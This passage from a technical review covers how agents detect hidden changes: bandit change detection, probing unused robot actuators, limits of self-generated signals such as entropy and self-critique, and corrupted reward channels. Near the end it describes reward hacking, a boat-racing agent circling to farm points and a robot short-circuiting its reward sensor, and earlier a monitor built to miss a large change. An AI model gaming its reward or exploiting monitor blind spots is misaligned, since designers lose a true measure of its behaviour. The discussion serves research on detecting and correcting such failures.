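Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues extend this approach to nine types of bandit problem in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026). Their agent takes each action from a chosen set once, follows its ordinary algorithm for a while and then repeats the sweep. When the detector finds a change in any recorded reward, the agent starts learning from scratch. The set need not contain every action if the actions' rewards are related. For instance, if reward is a linear function of ten known features, ten suitable actions are enough to reveal any change. In most of these settings, regret grows as $\sqrt{(N_T+1)T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $N_T$ is the number of changes. This guarantee requires the changes to be large enough to detect and far enough apart.

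The schedule covered by the guarantee forces few sweeps in short runs. The experiments lasted 50,000 steps, and for a run of that length with ten probing actions, the formula puts about 165,000 steps between the first two sweeps. The detector also monitored rewards from the agent's ordinary choices, so the good results in short runs are weak evidence that the forced sweeps themselves work.

An agent also rarely knows how often its environment will change. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves essentially the best possible regret without knowing the number of changes, provided the rewards are fixed in advance. No algorithm can do this if the rewards may adapt to the agent's choices. MASTER, a prominent earlier method, was also meant to work without knowing the number of changes, but *DARLING* (2026)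 describes an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound that may be hard to fix.

Forced exploration is less important if every possible change affects the favoured action's reward. A full sign reversal changes that reward unless it is zero. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a similar case in automatic control, where a well-tuned controller leaves only unavoidable noise in the system's output. The changes it considers all raise the output above that noise level, so the controller can detect them during normal operation. The controller's regret grows only logarithmically, which doesn't contradict the bandit result because no improvement can go unobserved.

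### Dormant changes and the mirrored camera

A change is dormant under a policy if the old and the new system give the same probability to everything the agent could observe while following that policy. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, define this for changes in the transition dynamics. Write $\pi_0$ for the current policy and $\xi_T$ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions up to time $T$. The change is dormant if

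$$P^{\pi_0}_{\text{old}}(\xi_T) = P^{\pi_0}_{\text{new}}(\xi_T) \quad \text{for every } \xi_T$$

at all times $T$ before the agent receives its next task. For an agent that sees its rewards, the trajectory would have to include them too. A sufficient condition is that the policy never takes an action in a state where the old and new transition probabilities differ. Under this condition, no calculation on the agent's data can reveal the change. The condition concerns only one policy, whereas the proof that some reversals are undetectable required identical histories under every policy.

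Li (2026), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, gives a minimal example. Two situations have the same outcome if the agent waits and different outcomes if it uses an object. An agent that only waits cannot tell them apart, but it has no grounds to conclude that they are the same. If a memory system merged the records of the two situations, the agent's waiting policy would be unaffected, but the agent would lose a distinction it might need later.

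With a little random exploration, a change is no longer strictly dormant, but it can still be nearly dormant. An agent that tries its avoided action on 0.5% of steps has a 61% chance of never trying it in 100 steps. If the change affects only that action, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test on those 100 steps add up to at least 0.61.

Two changes can hide each other, as in Wibowo and colleagues' example of a mirrored camera. The agent starts fewer episodes on the left than before, but its camera now swaps left and right, so it sees "left" just as often. An outside observer who could also see the agent's true position would notice the difference, because the share of starts in which the agent is on the left and sees "left" falls from 70% to zero. Wibowo and colleagues point out that changes in separate mechanisms cannot cancel out in the complete record of positions and observations,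 only in part of it.

The agent can detect the changes by moving. Suppose there are only two positions, with a wall at each end, and the agent sees "left" and tries to step right. Before the changes, it would then see "right". Afterwards, it sees "left" when it is at the right-hand wall, so it stays where it is and still sees "left". An agent that always stood still would never discover this. If the controls were mirrored as well, even moving would not help, because every sequence of actions would produce the same images as before.

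### Diagnosing an unused actuator

Nguyen and Huynh study a robot with a faulty actuator, the part that turns a command into force. Suppose one joint delivers only 35% of the commanded force. If the current task never uses that joint, the controller commands zero force, and the joint delivers zero with or without the fault. The robot moves exactly as before, but its next task may depend on the joint.

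The robot has to prepare before it knows what that task will be. Each probe in its library moves one actuator in a short pattern of pulses. A learned model predicts how the robot should respond if the actuator works and if it is at 35% strength. The method, EG-MPT, measures how far the actual response departs from normal in the direction a fault would produce, and sorts the result into one of five categories.

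The robot keeps a probability for each possible fault location and for "no fault", and updates these by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose it gives "no fault" a probability of 50% and each of two joints 25%. A probe of the first joint produces a strong departure 80% of the time if that joint is faulty and 10% of the time otherwise. If the probe does produce one, the probability that the first joint is faulty rises to 73%, while "no fault" falls to 18% and the second joint to 9%.

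To choose its next probe, the robot compares how much each one is likely to improve its later decisions relative to its cost:

$$q^\star = \arg\max_q \frac{\rho(b) - \mathbb{E}[\rho(b')]}{\omega_q}$$

Here $b$ is the current set of probabilities, $b'$ the set after the probe, $\omega_q$ the penalty for probe $q$, and $\rho$ the expected loss from acting on a given set. The loss gives more weight to actuators needed for likely or important future tasks, so probing an actuator that no future task uses is worth little, even if the robot is very unsure about it.

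The robot also estimates the fault's severity from the strength of the response. It uses this estimate only if the response fits a fault better than it fits normal operation. The estimate never affects the probabilities of the fault locations, so an error in it cannot lead the robot to probe the wrong joint or raise a false alarm.

The robot then adjusts its commands. If it knew that a joint had 35% of its strength, it would multiply the command by about 2.9. If it thought 35% and full strength equally likely, it would multiply by only 1.2, because a large correction would badly overshoot in a healthy joint. For each possible task it also predicts the mean return $\hat\mu$ and the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and calculates a lower bound:

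$$L = \hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\hat\sigma$$

If the predictive model is accurate, the return will be at least $L$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With the study's $\alpha$ of 0.10, $L$ is three standard deviations below the mean. The robot uses its corrected policy only if $L$ is at least 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Otherwise it abstains and uses a fallback policy. A predicted return of 0.94 passes if the standard deviation is 0.02 but fails if it is 0.05.

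### What the probes found

Nguyen and Huynh tested the method on six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one unused actuator dropped to 35% strength at an unannounced time. The robot could run one eight-step probe every five rounds and up to two further test movements after an alarm. They compared the method with seven other ways of choosing probes, including random choice, using the same library and budget.

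| Robot | Unused actuators | Faults detected, random probes | Faults detected, EG-MPT | Return, best other method | Return, EG-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Hopper | 2 | 88.0% | 98.5% | 0.892 | 0.994 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 75.0% | 0.969 | 0.987 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 73.5% | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 55.5% | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 16.5% | 0.993 | 0.992 |

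Choosing probes well helped most on the robots with five or seven unused actuators, and its advantage over random probing grew with the number of chances to probe. In another test on four of the robots, EG-MPT detected 20% of faults with two chances, 48% with four and 69% with six, while random probing detected 9%, 13% and 17%.

A method's return is a poor indicator of how often it detected the fault. On Ant, the method with the highest return detected only 6% of faults. The return is averaged over all the tasks that might come next. A single failed joint matters mainly for the task that needs it, so a robot can do well on average and still fail badly on that task.

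At most 10% of returns should have fallen below the lower bounds, but on four of the robots about 15% did. In simulations of a two-legged walker with fault severities that the calibration had not covered, the figure was 27%, even though the robot abstained in 64% of cases. Mild faults also remained hard to measure because the responses were close to the noise level. With an actuator at 70% strength, EG-MPT did no better than the best other method.

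The approach worked less well when Nguyen and Huynh applied it to a problem without actuators, an inventory system in which a supplier delivered only part of each order. The method wrongly declared the system ready in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with at most about 1% for the best alternative. Delivery times and backlogs delayed the fault's effect on customers, so a short response to a probe was not enough to predict the outcome. A hidden change in reward would pose a further difficulty. The robot can detect a weak joint from its own movement, but probing an avoided action reveals a change in reward only if the agent can observe the reward or some trace of it.

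### Costs and dangers of probing

Probing takes time away from useful work, and an agent may have good reason to avoid an action. To address the first problem, the study applies a penalty of 0.01 for each step of a probe, or 0.08 for an eight-step probe, and the robot chooses the probe that offers the most relative to its penalty. The study also limits the number of probes and sets the alarm threshold so that about 5% of trials without a fault should trigger an alarm. Gentle probes can be enough. On three of the robots, increasing the size of the pulses from 0.10 to 0.25 raised the return on tasks that needed the faulty actuator from 0.889 to 0.925, but a further increase to 0.35 added only 0.001.

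Whether a probe is worthwhile depends on how likely a change is and how long the agent could benefit. In the two-action example, suppose 50 steps remain and rewards have no noise. Trying the avoided action once loses 1 if nothing has changed and gains 50 if its reward has risen to 2. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of that rise is above about 2%.

This calculation assumes that the worst loss is small. If the avoided action might destroy the robot, a penalty of 0.01 per step understates the risk. The study's simulated probes start from a saved state that the program can restore, but a physical robot cannot be reset this way. Abstaining protects the robot only after the probes are over, and only if the fallback policy is safe.

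Nguyen and Huynh acknowledge that their bounds are not formal safety guarantees. They recommend combining the method with physical limits, independent monitoring and human oversight, and leave designing probes under explicit safety constraints to future work. Until then, an engineer can exclude dangerous probes from the library, but any fault that only those probes would expose stays hidden.

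## What can an agent's own signals reveal?

A robot that tests a weak joint detects the fault because the joint moves less than its model predicted. The robot computes that prediction error itself, but the calculation depends on the joint's measured movement. A self-generated signal can reveal a change only if the change has already affected something the agent observed.

To put this precisely, write a signal as $Z = f(h_t, U)$, where $h_t$ is the agent's history and $U$ stands for any random numbers the agent uses. The agent's internal state adds no further information, because it results from the agent's starting state, its history and chance. If nothing has changed in world A and something has changed in world B, then

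$$d_{TV}\big(P_A(Z), P_B(Z)\big) \leq d_{TV}\big(P_A(h_t), P_B(h_t)\big)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. No signal can separate the two worlds better than the full history does.

Signals can still be useful, because agents often have evidence that they fail to use. An agent that reads 0.5 at the edge goal and keeps walking there already has what it needs to detect the swap. A good signal makes that reading stand out instead of hiding it in an average.

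### Seven signals compared

The table shows how seven common signals respond to three kinds of change. In the "unseen" column, the agent receives no score and its observations stay the same. In the last column, the agent's usual actions have different effects that it can observe. The entries follow from how each signal works, not from a single experiment.

| Signal | How the agent computes it | Rewards reverse visibly | Rewards reverse unseen | Dynamics change |
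|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation error | Compares predicted with actual observations | No change until the agent behaves differently | No change | Rises |
| Reward error | Compares predicted with actual rewards | Rises at once | Unavailable | Rises if the agent earns visibly less or more |
| Disagreement among models | Compares the predictions of separately trained models | No change until a model learns from the new rewards | No change | Rises in situations the models judge differently |
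| Confidence or entropy | Measures how widely the agent spreads its probabilities | Confidence may fall during relearning and then return | No change | May change in unfamiliar situations |
| Policy drift | Compares action probabilities before and after an update | Rises during relearning | No change | Rises if the agent has to relearn |
| Agreement among answers | Samples several answers to one question | Changes only if the model reads the new score | No change | Changes only if the model reads the new result |
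| Written self-critique | Has the model judge its own plan | Can point out that a score contradicts a note | Has only the old notes to rely on | Can point out that a result contradicts a note |

The reward error is the only signal that responds directly and immediately to a visible reversal. It is also the only one the agent cannot compute when rewards are hidden, because a learned model may still predict a reward, but the agent observes no reward to compare with the prediction.

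### Errors in predicted observations and rewards

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, monitor both kinds of prediction error. Their agents use DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy largely on experience imagined by that model. At each step the model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. The agent later computes the average error:

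$$e_{\text{rew}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \left|\hat r_{t+i} - r_{t+i}\right|$$

It does the same for each observed variable and averages the results. If either the reward error or the average observation error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the agent starts retraining.

Reward and observation error compensate for each other's weaknesses. Rewards may arrive rarely or late, while observation error doesn't show whether a change affects the task. Domberg and Schildbach tested a model car, one-tenth the size of a real one, that earned reward for speed and lost it for hitting the walls. When they put socks on its rear wheels, it sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely moved. The average concealed a clear peak in the error for one variable, the speed at which the car turned. If an agent tracks 20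 variables with equal errors and one of those errors increases tenfold, the average rises by only 45%.

A persistent observation error also doesn't mean that the policy is bad. When the researchers first moved the policy from a simulator to the real car, both the observation error and the driving got worse. After retraining, the reward returned to roughly its simulated level, but the observation error stayed somewhat higher than in the simulator.

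Domberg and Schildbach leave changes in the reward function to future work, so they did not test a reversal. If the agent expects a reward of 1 and starts receiving −1, the reward error should jump from about 0 to 2 while the observation error stays the same. In their earlier study, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), they could not distinguish some changes in the environment from noise in the observation error.

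Agents that are still learning pose another difficulty, because their prediction errors change even when the world does not. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, handles this by comparing each error with recent ones. Let $z_t$ be the number of standard deviations by which the current error in predicting the dynamics exceeds its recent average. The detector keeps a running total,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

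and raises an alarm when this passes 8. It takes a reading every 100 frames of the simulation. An error that stays two standard deviations above average adds 1.5 per reading and triggers the alarm at the sixth, after 600 frames.

Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walker in three runs. The detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames later, with no earlier false alarms. It could miss a slow change because its baseline moves with recent errors, and Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. The detector also tracks only the error in the dynamics, which would probably stay low after a visible reward reversal until the agent's new behaviour took it into unfamiliar states.

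An agent cannot tell from an alarm how much of its experience is out of date. Discarding most of the old experience helped a great deal when gravity was doubled. But when Yang increased gravity by only 50%, an agent that kept its old experience recovered to a return of about 900, while one that discarded it reached about 716.

### Monitors that lose the direction of an error

An agent that tracks the size of its prediction errors but ignores their sign can miss a reversal even when it sees every reward. For example, suppose an action gives +1 on 60% of trials and −1 on 40%, and the agent correctly predicts an average reward of 0.2. After a sign reversal, the action gives +1 on 40% of trials and −1 on 60%.

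| Measure | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Average error, with its sign | 0 | −0.40 |

An agent that tracks only the size of its errors would need many trials to distinguish 0.96 from 1.04. Hallberg Szabadváry discusses a monitor with this weakness. Its score depends on the square of each error, so it contains no information about the error's sign.

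His analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to use the likelihood ratio as the monitor's score. This ratio is the probability of an observation after the change divided by its probability before. For any particular change, he divides the difference between the old and new data into a part that affects the score and a part that does not, and the second part vanishes when the score is the likelihood ratio. In the example above, a reward of −1 has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a reward of +1 has a ratio of 0.67. A Bayesian agent would multiply its odds of a reversal by these factors. The designer must specify the expected change in advance, and a score that works perfectly for one change may miss another.

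*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a monitor that misses a large change. A forecaster predicts a quantity $Y$ from another quantity $X$ using their exact distribution, in which $Y$ is on average half of $X$. The monitor scores each outcome by how probable it was given $X$. Both quantities have a standard deviation of 1. The mean of $X$ then moves from 0 to 20 and the mean of $Y$ from 0 to 10, so the old and new data form separate clusters. The monitor raises no alarm, because $Y$ is still half of $X$ on average. When both means instead move only to 2, that relation no longer holds, and the monitor's measure of evidence for a change grows past $10^{255}$.

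The missed change leaves the forecaster's predictions as accurate as before. A reward reversal is the opposite case, in which the inputs stay the same and their relation to the outcome changes. (Solozobov cites conformal blindness as an example of a changed relation, but in that construction the inputs change and the relation stays the same.) If $Y$ became minus half of $X$, the forecaster's average squared error would rise from 0.75 to 1.75, and a monitor of this kind could detect the change, but only because it sees the outcomes.

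### Confidence, entropy and disagreement

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the available options:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$$

An agent that heads for the edge goal with 99% probability and for the corner with 1% has an entropy of 0.06, compared with 0.69 for an agent that chooses at random. Swapping the two rewards does not itself change either number. The entropy depends on what the agent has learned, so it changes only when the agent learns something else.

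In Solozobov's loan experiment, the entropy and confidence readings did not change even when Solozobov flipped a quarter of the repayment outcomes. Yet without any artificial changes, two of the four monitors had passed their alarm thresholds by 2009, and all four stayed past them from 2012 to 2018. These alarms had some basis, because the borrowers had changed since the model was trained in 2008. But a lender cannot use an alarm that stays on for seven years to tell when the relation between features and repayment changes.

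Solozobov suggests that disagreement among models is the most promising signal for detecting attacks that leave the inputs unchanged, but does not test it. Sanderink shows that if the models are fixed, this signal has the same limit as the other signals. Two fixed models given the same input always disagree by the same amount, so their disagreement cannot reveal a change that affects only the outcome. If one of the models keeps learning from outcomes, it may begin to disagree with the other after a reversal, which makes the evidence in those outcomes easier to see.

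Nor can an agent always strengthen a weak signal by averaging it over many cases. Sanderink gives the variance of an average of $N$ scores, where each has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two scores is $\rho$:

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho\right]$$

The average of 100 independent scores has 10% of the standard deviation of a single score. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, the average has 46%, and adding more scores can't reduce this below about 45%. An agent that averages its confidence over 100 notes from the same few sessions may have this problem, because a shared mistake would affect them all.

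Sanderink's better monitor also uses outcomes, in the form of the stock rankings' recent accuracy. It combines this accuracy with measures of input drift and disagreement, and gives accuracy the largest weight. The probability that it ranks a good trading day above a bad one is 0.72, compared with 0.45 for a rule based on market volatility.

Confidence can also become less reliable as a model trains. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with a program that marked each final answer right or wrong. They measured entropy at critical points in the reasoning, where the model was relatively uncertain and training had changed its probabilities. Entropy fell in both correct and incorrect solutions, but it fell faster in the incorrect ones and ended lower, meaning that the trained model was more confident at these points when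 it was reasoning towards a wrong answer.

The marks in that experiment were accurate and never reversed, so it shows that a model can be wrong when its entropy is low, even without a hidden change. To correct the problem, Chen and colleagues reward confidence in solutions that the checking program marks as right and penalise confidence in those it marks as wrong. The model computes its own entropy, but external feedback determines whether that entropy should increase or decrease.

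Agents can also state their confidence in words. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made after it, even though the agent knew less. These differences were not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

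### Agreement among repeated answers

Another common check is to ask a language model the same question several times. If it gives a different answer each time, it is probably guessing. If the answers agree, users may take the agreement as a sign that the answers are correct.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on trivia and science questions. For each question, they took the model's main answer and 15 more produced with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested how well several detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. In the table, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

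| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model's own judgement that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Disagreement was the better detector of errors that varied, but it was useless or misleading for self-consistent errors. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

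A stale note is likely to produce errors of the second kind. The assistant from the dinner example reads the same note, with the same phone number, each time it answers. If it trusts the note, asking it 15 more times produces 15 more payments to the stranger. Random sampling varies the answers but adds no information about who now owns the phone number.

Tan and colleagues improved detection for all four models in these tests by combining a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity with one trained on a second model's. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The second model had been trained separately and could have learned facts that the first had not. It gives no such advantage if both models rely on the same stale note about a recent change.

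### Self-critique without outside feedback

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to review it without feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model when its answer was wrong. Results from newer tests are more mixed.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, then review and revise their answers without outside help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. This is hard to solve but easy to check, because the model can substitute its values into the formula. Another was a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems. The table shows the share of questions whose answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

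| Model | Formulas: corrected | Formulas: spoiled | Multiple choice: corrected | Multiple choice: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

On the formulas, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and made few correct answers wrong. On the multiple-choice problems, two of the five models did slightly worse after revising. In a word game with no single correct answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

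In the formula task, the formula is in front of the model and still applies, so the model can find a mistake by checking its work carefully. After a hidden reversal of the priority scale, an agent can find its mistake through self-critique only if it has read back the stored task. Otherwise it can only check that its plan agrees with its notes, and even a thorough review would lead it to approve the wrong action, because the plan follows correctly from a premise that is no longer true.

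A more capable model does not necessarily correct a larger share of its errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites evidence of an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which weaker models fix more of their own errors because stronger models make deeper ones. Stav and colleagues' figures support this only for some tasks. On open-ended reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 9% of its wrong answers and Mistral Large corrected 15%. On the formulas, Gemini corrected all of its few errors and Mistral corrected about half.

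A model trained on its own judgements also still needs outside evidence. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that such training mainly increased the model's confidence in problem-solving methods it already had. Training with correct answers gave better results, especially on problems unlike those the model had practised.

In a related experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), learners tried to recover a hidden rule over repeated rounds of training. Those that trained only on their own output remained consistent with themselves but hardly improved on an external test. Adding independent checks of randomly chosen cases raised final accuracy by 45 percentage points, to 99%.

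### Learning how far to trust experience

In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a method that relies more on policy drift and entropy. They consider an agent that cannot tell which of its rewards are reliable. They expect misleading rewards to disturb the agent's learning in a recognisable way, which would let the agent estimate how far to trust each experience and learn less from doubtful ones.

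They call the framework Monitor-Trust-Regulator. The monitor tracks how much the policy changes between updates, how consistently the agent prefers the same action and how much its entropy fluctuates. It covers the last 50 updates. Every 1,000 steps, a clustering method sorts these measurements into a stable and an unstable group. The trust in an experience $u$, written $w(u)$, is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable group. The regulator then multiplies each update by the trust:

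$$\Delta = -\,w(u) \times \eta \times g(u)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the agent's parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g(u)$ is the gradient, the direction in which the training loss rises fastest. An experience with a trust of 0.4 has 40% of its normal effect. Trust changes more slowly than the policy and never removes an experience permanently, so the agent can revise its judgement later.

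Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. In the main test, rewards were clean for the first 30% of training, corrupted for the next 40% and clean again for the rest. The agent received no notice of these phases. Two other tests used different disturbances.

| Disturbance | Reward the agent received | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
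| Random replacement in the middle of training | On 30% of steps, a random number between −1 and 1 | Fell, levelled off above zero, then recovered gradually |
| Unbiased noise | The true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 | Formed gradually and settled at a moderate level |
| Inversion at the start of training | For the first 30% of training, the true reward with its sign reversed | Fell early, then recovered once the true rewards returned |

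Over five runs, the final return averaged 854 with the trust mechanism and 805 without it. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was over 100 in both groups. The worst result improved more, from 383 to 634. When corruption occurred only in certain states, the average return improved much more, from 1,054 to 1,914.

The random replacements in the main test were less misleading than they may seem. They average zero, so the expected reward is

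$$0.7 \times r + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7\,r$$

When corruption shrinks every reward by the same proportion on average, the best policy stays the best. Such corruption makes learning harder but, unlike a sign reversal, does not steer the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Corruption that affects only some states can mislead the agent in this way, because it shrinks rewards in those states and leaves the others intact.

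The paper's claim that performance can recover while beliefs do not comes from a different experiment, in which a network learned to classify digits. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, Zhang and colleagues labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. They then restored the correct labels. The network reached about 98% accuracy, but its entropy, which had fallen quickly while the labels were wrong, stayed low. They interpret this as a lasting effect of the early errors and call it "epistemic lock-in".

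The evidence for that interpretation is weak. A network that is right 98% of the time should be confident, and the paper reports no entropy curve for a network trained only on correct labels. Zhang and colleagues also show that entropy can distinguish the misleading phase from the clean one with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But entropy normally falls during training, and the misleading phase came first, so the score may partly reflect how long the network had trained. The experiment did not use the trust signal to correct anything.

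### Would a consistent reversal look trustworthy?

The inversion test is the closest to a hidden reward reversal, but it came at the start of training, when the agent had no established policy for the reversed rewards to contradict. New agents also change their policies a lot even without inverted rewards, which may explain some of the early fall in trust.

If rewards reverse after the agent has learned a good policy, trust would probably fall at first. The new rewards would push the policy away from its old behaviour, which would increase policy drift and change the agent's preferred actions. If the new rewards are correct, lowering trust is a mistake, because the agent would learn less from the evidence it most needs. With a step size of 0.1, the simple value-learning agent needed seven penalties to abandon an action that used to earn +1. If trust fell to 0.5, the effective step size would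 be 0.05, and the same agent would need 14.

The reversed rewards would be as consistent as the original ones, so once the agent had adapted, its policy would settle, its entropy would stop fluctuating and trust should return. The monitor measures whether learning is stable, and an agent can learn just as steadily from $-R$ as from $R$. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, so how quickly trust would fall and return is unknown.

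If the agent receives no rewards, the first stage never happens. An agent that has stopped learning has no policy drift, always prefers the same actions and has constant entropy. Its experience looks stable by these measures, however long ago the reward reversed.

Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to the conditions they tested. They do not claim that internal signals are enough against an adversary that adapts to the agent, and they leave open when the stability of learning indicates whether experience is reliable. The mechanism also needs careful tuning. Trust became erratic when the agent updated it too often and responded too slowly when updates were too rare. Applying the mechanism to the agent's value estimates as well as its policy made learning unstable.

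## When the reward signal flips, has the task changed or is the signal broken?

An agent whose rewards suddenly turn into penalties can detect the change, but it may not be able to tell whether the task has changed or a fault or attack has corrupted the reward signal, because both can produce exactly the same rewards. If the task has changed, the new rewards are correct and the agent should follow them. If the signal has been corrupted, the task is the same as before and the agent should ignore the new rewards.

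### Two explanations for the same rewards

Suppose one action has always given a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0, and the two rewards then swap. The task may have changed, making the second action better, or the sensor may be broken and reversing the rewards, in which case the first action is still better. As in the two-world argument, nothing the agent observes can favour either explanation.

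The agent can only compare how likely a task change and a broken signal were beforehand. If the task changes in 2% of months and a fault reverses the signal in 1%, a flip is twice as likely to come from a changed task. The agent should then follow the new rewards, and it will be wrong one time in three.

Waiting can help if somebody repairs faults. Suppose engineers repair a broken signal with a probability of 1% per step, while a changed task stays changed. If the rewards are still flipped after $n$ steps, the odds of a changed task have risen from 2 to 1 to

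$$\frac{2}{0.99^n} \text{ to } 1$$

That is about 5.5 to 1 after 100 steps and 41 to 1 after 300. But if nobody has noticed the fault, nobody will repair it, so the agent learns nothing by waiting.

When the agent should change its policy also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If acting on false rewards does ten times as much harm as ignoring true ones, the agent should keep its old policy until a changed task is ten times as likely as a fault, which takes 161 steps in this example.

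### Discounting surprising rewards

A designer who worries about faults can make the agent give less weight to unexpected rewards. Suppose the earlier agent, with a step size of 0.1 and a reward that changes from +1 to −1, also multiplies each correction by a fixed weight.

| Weight on surprising rewards | False penalties the agent withstands | Real penalties before it responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
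| 0.5 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 69 |
| 0 | Any number | It never responds |

For each additional false penalty the agent can withstand, it incurs one more real penalty after a genuine reversal. The same trade-off applies to Monitor-Trust-Regulator, which adjusts the weight according to how stable learning is.

A strict filter is the riskiest version. If an agent expects a reward of 1 and discards any reward below 0.4 as a sensor error, it will discard every −1 after a real reversal. Its expectation then never changes, so it keeps discarding them.

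The trade-off is minor when faults are brief. An agent that acts on the median of its last five rewards ignores one or two stray penalties in a row but still responds to a lasting reversal after three reversed rewards. This protects it against a sensor that fails briefly, but not against an error that permanently inverts every reward.

### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the problem a formal model, the corrupt reward MDP. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which reflects what the designers want. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward, which is all the agent sees:

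$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game discovered it could score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. Its observed reward was about 20% higher than a winning strategy's, but the agent lost every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

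Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so a reversal turns $R$ into $1-R$. The two explanations for a flip then look like this.

| Explanation | True reward | What the corruption does | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has changed | $1-R(s)$ | Nothing | $1-R(s)$ |
| The signal is broken | $R(s)$ | Turns $x$ into $1-x$ | $1-R(s)$ |

Everitt and colleagues build their no-free-lunch theorem on pairs of worlds like these. Because the observed rewards match, an agent behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so if it earns a total of $G$ over $t$ steps in one world, it earns $t-G$ in the other.

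Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world. In the second, the highest possible total is $t-m$. The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to

$$(M-G) + \big[(t-m)-(t-G)\big] = M-m$$

At least one of these regrets is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more. The worst possible policy has a regret of $M-m$, so no agent can guarantee a regret below half of that. An agent that always maximizes its observed reward has no better guarantee than one that always minimizes it.

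The theorem assumes that any reward function and any corruption are possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider a world where at most a few states are corrupt, many states have high true rewards and the agent can stay in any state it likes. An agent that treats its observed reward only as evidence about the true one can still fail almost completely. After exploring every state, it settles on the one that looks best. But the assumptions also allow a world with the same observed rewards where that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose up to 0.99 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1.

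### Checking a reward from several places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If being in the shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, all the robot's evidence about the value of showering comes from a broken sensor. The robot could avoid this problem by asking somebody in the kitchen about the value of showering.

Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, because the agent can learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. They prove that an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one state it knows to be reliable, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ states are corrupt. In the second case, at most $q$ observations can be wrong, so most of them give the correct value.

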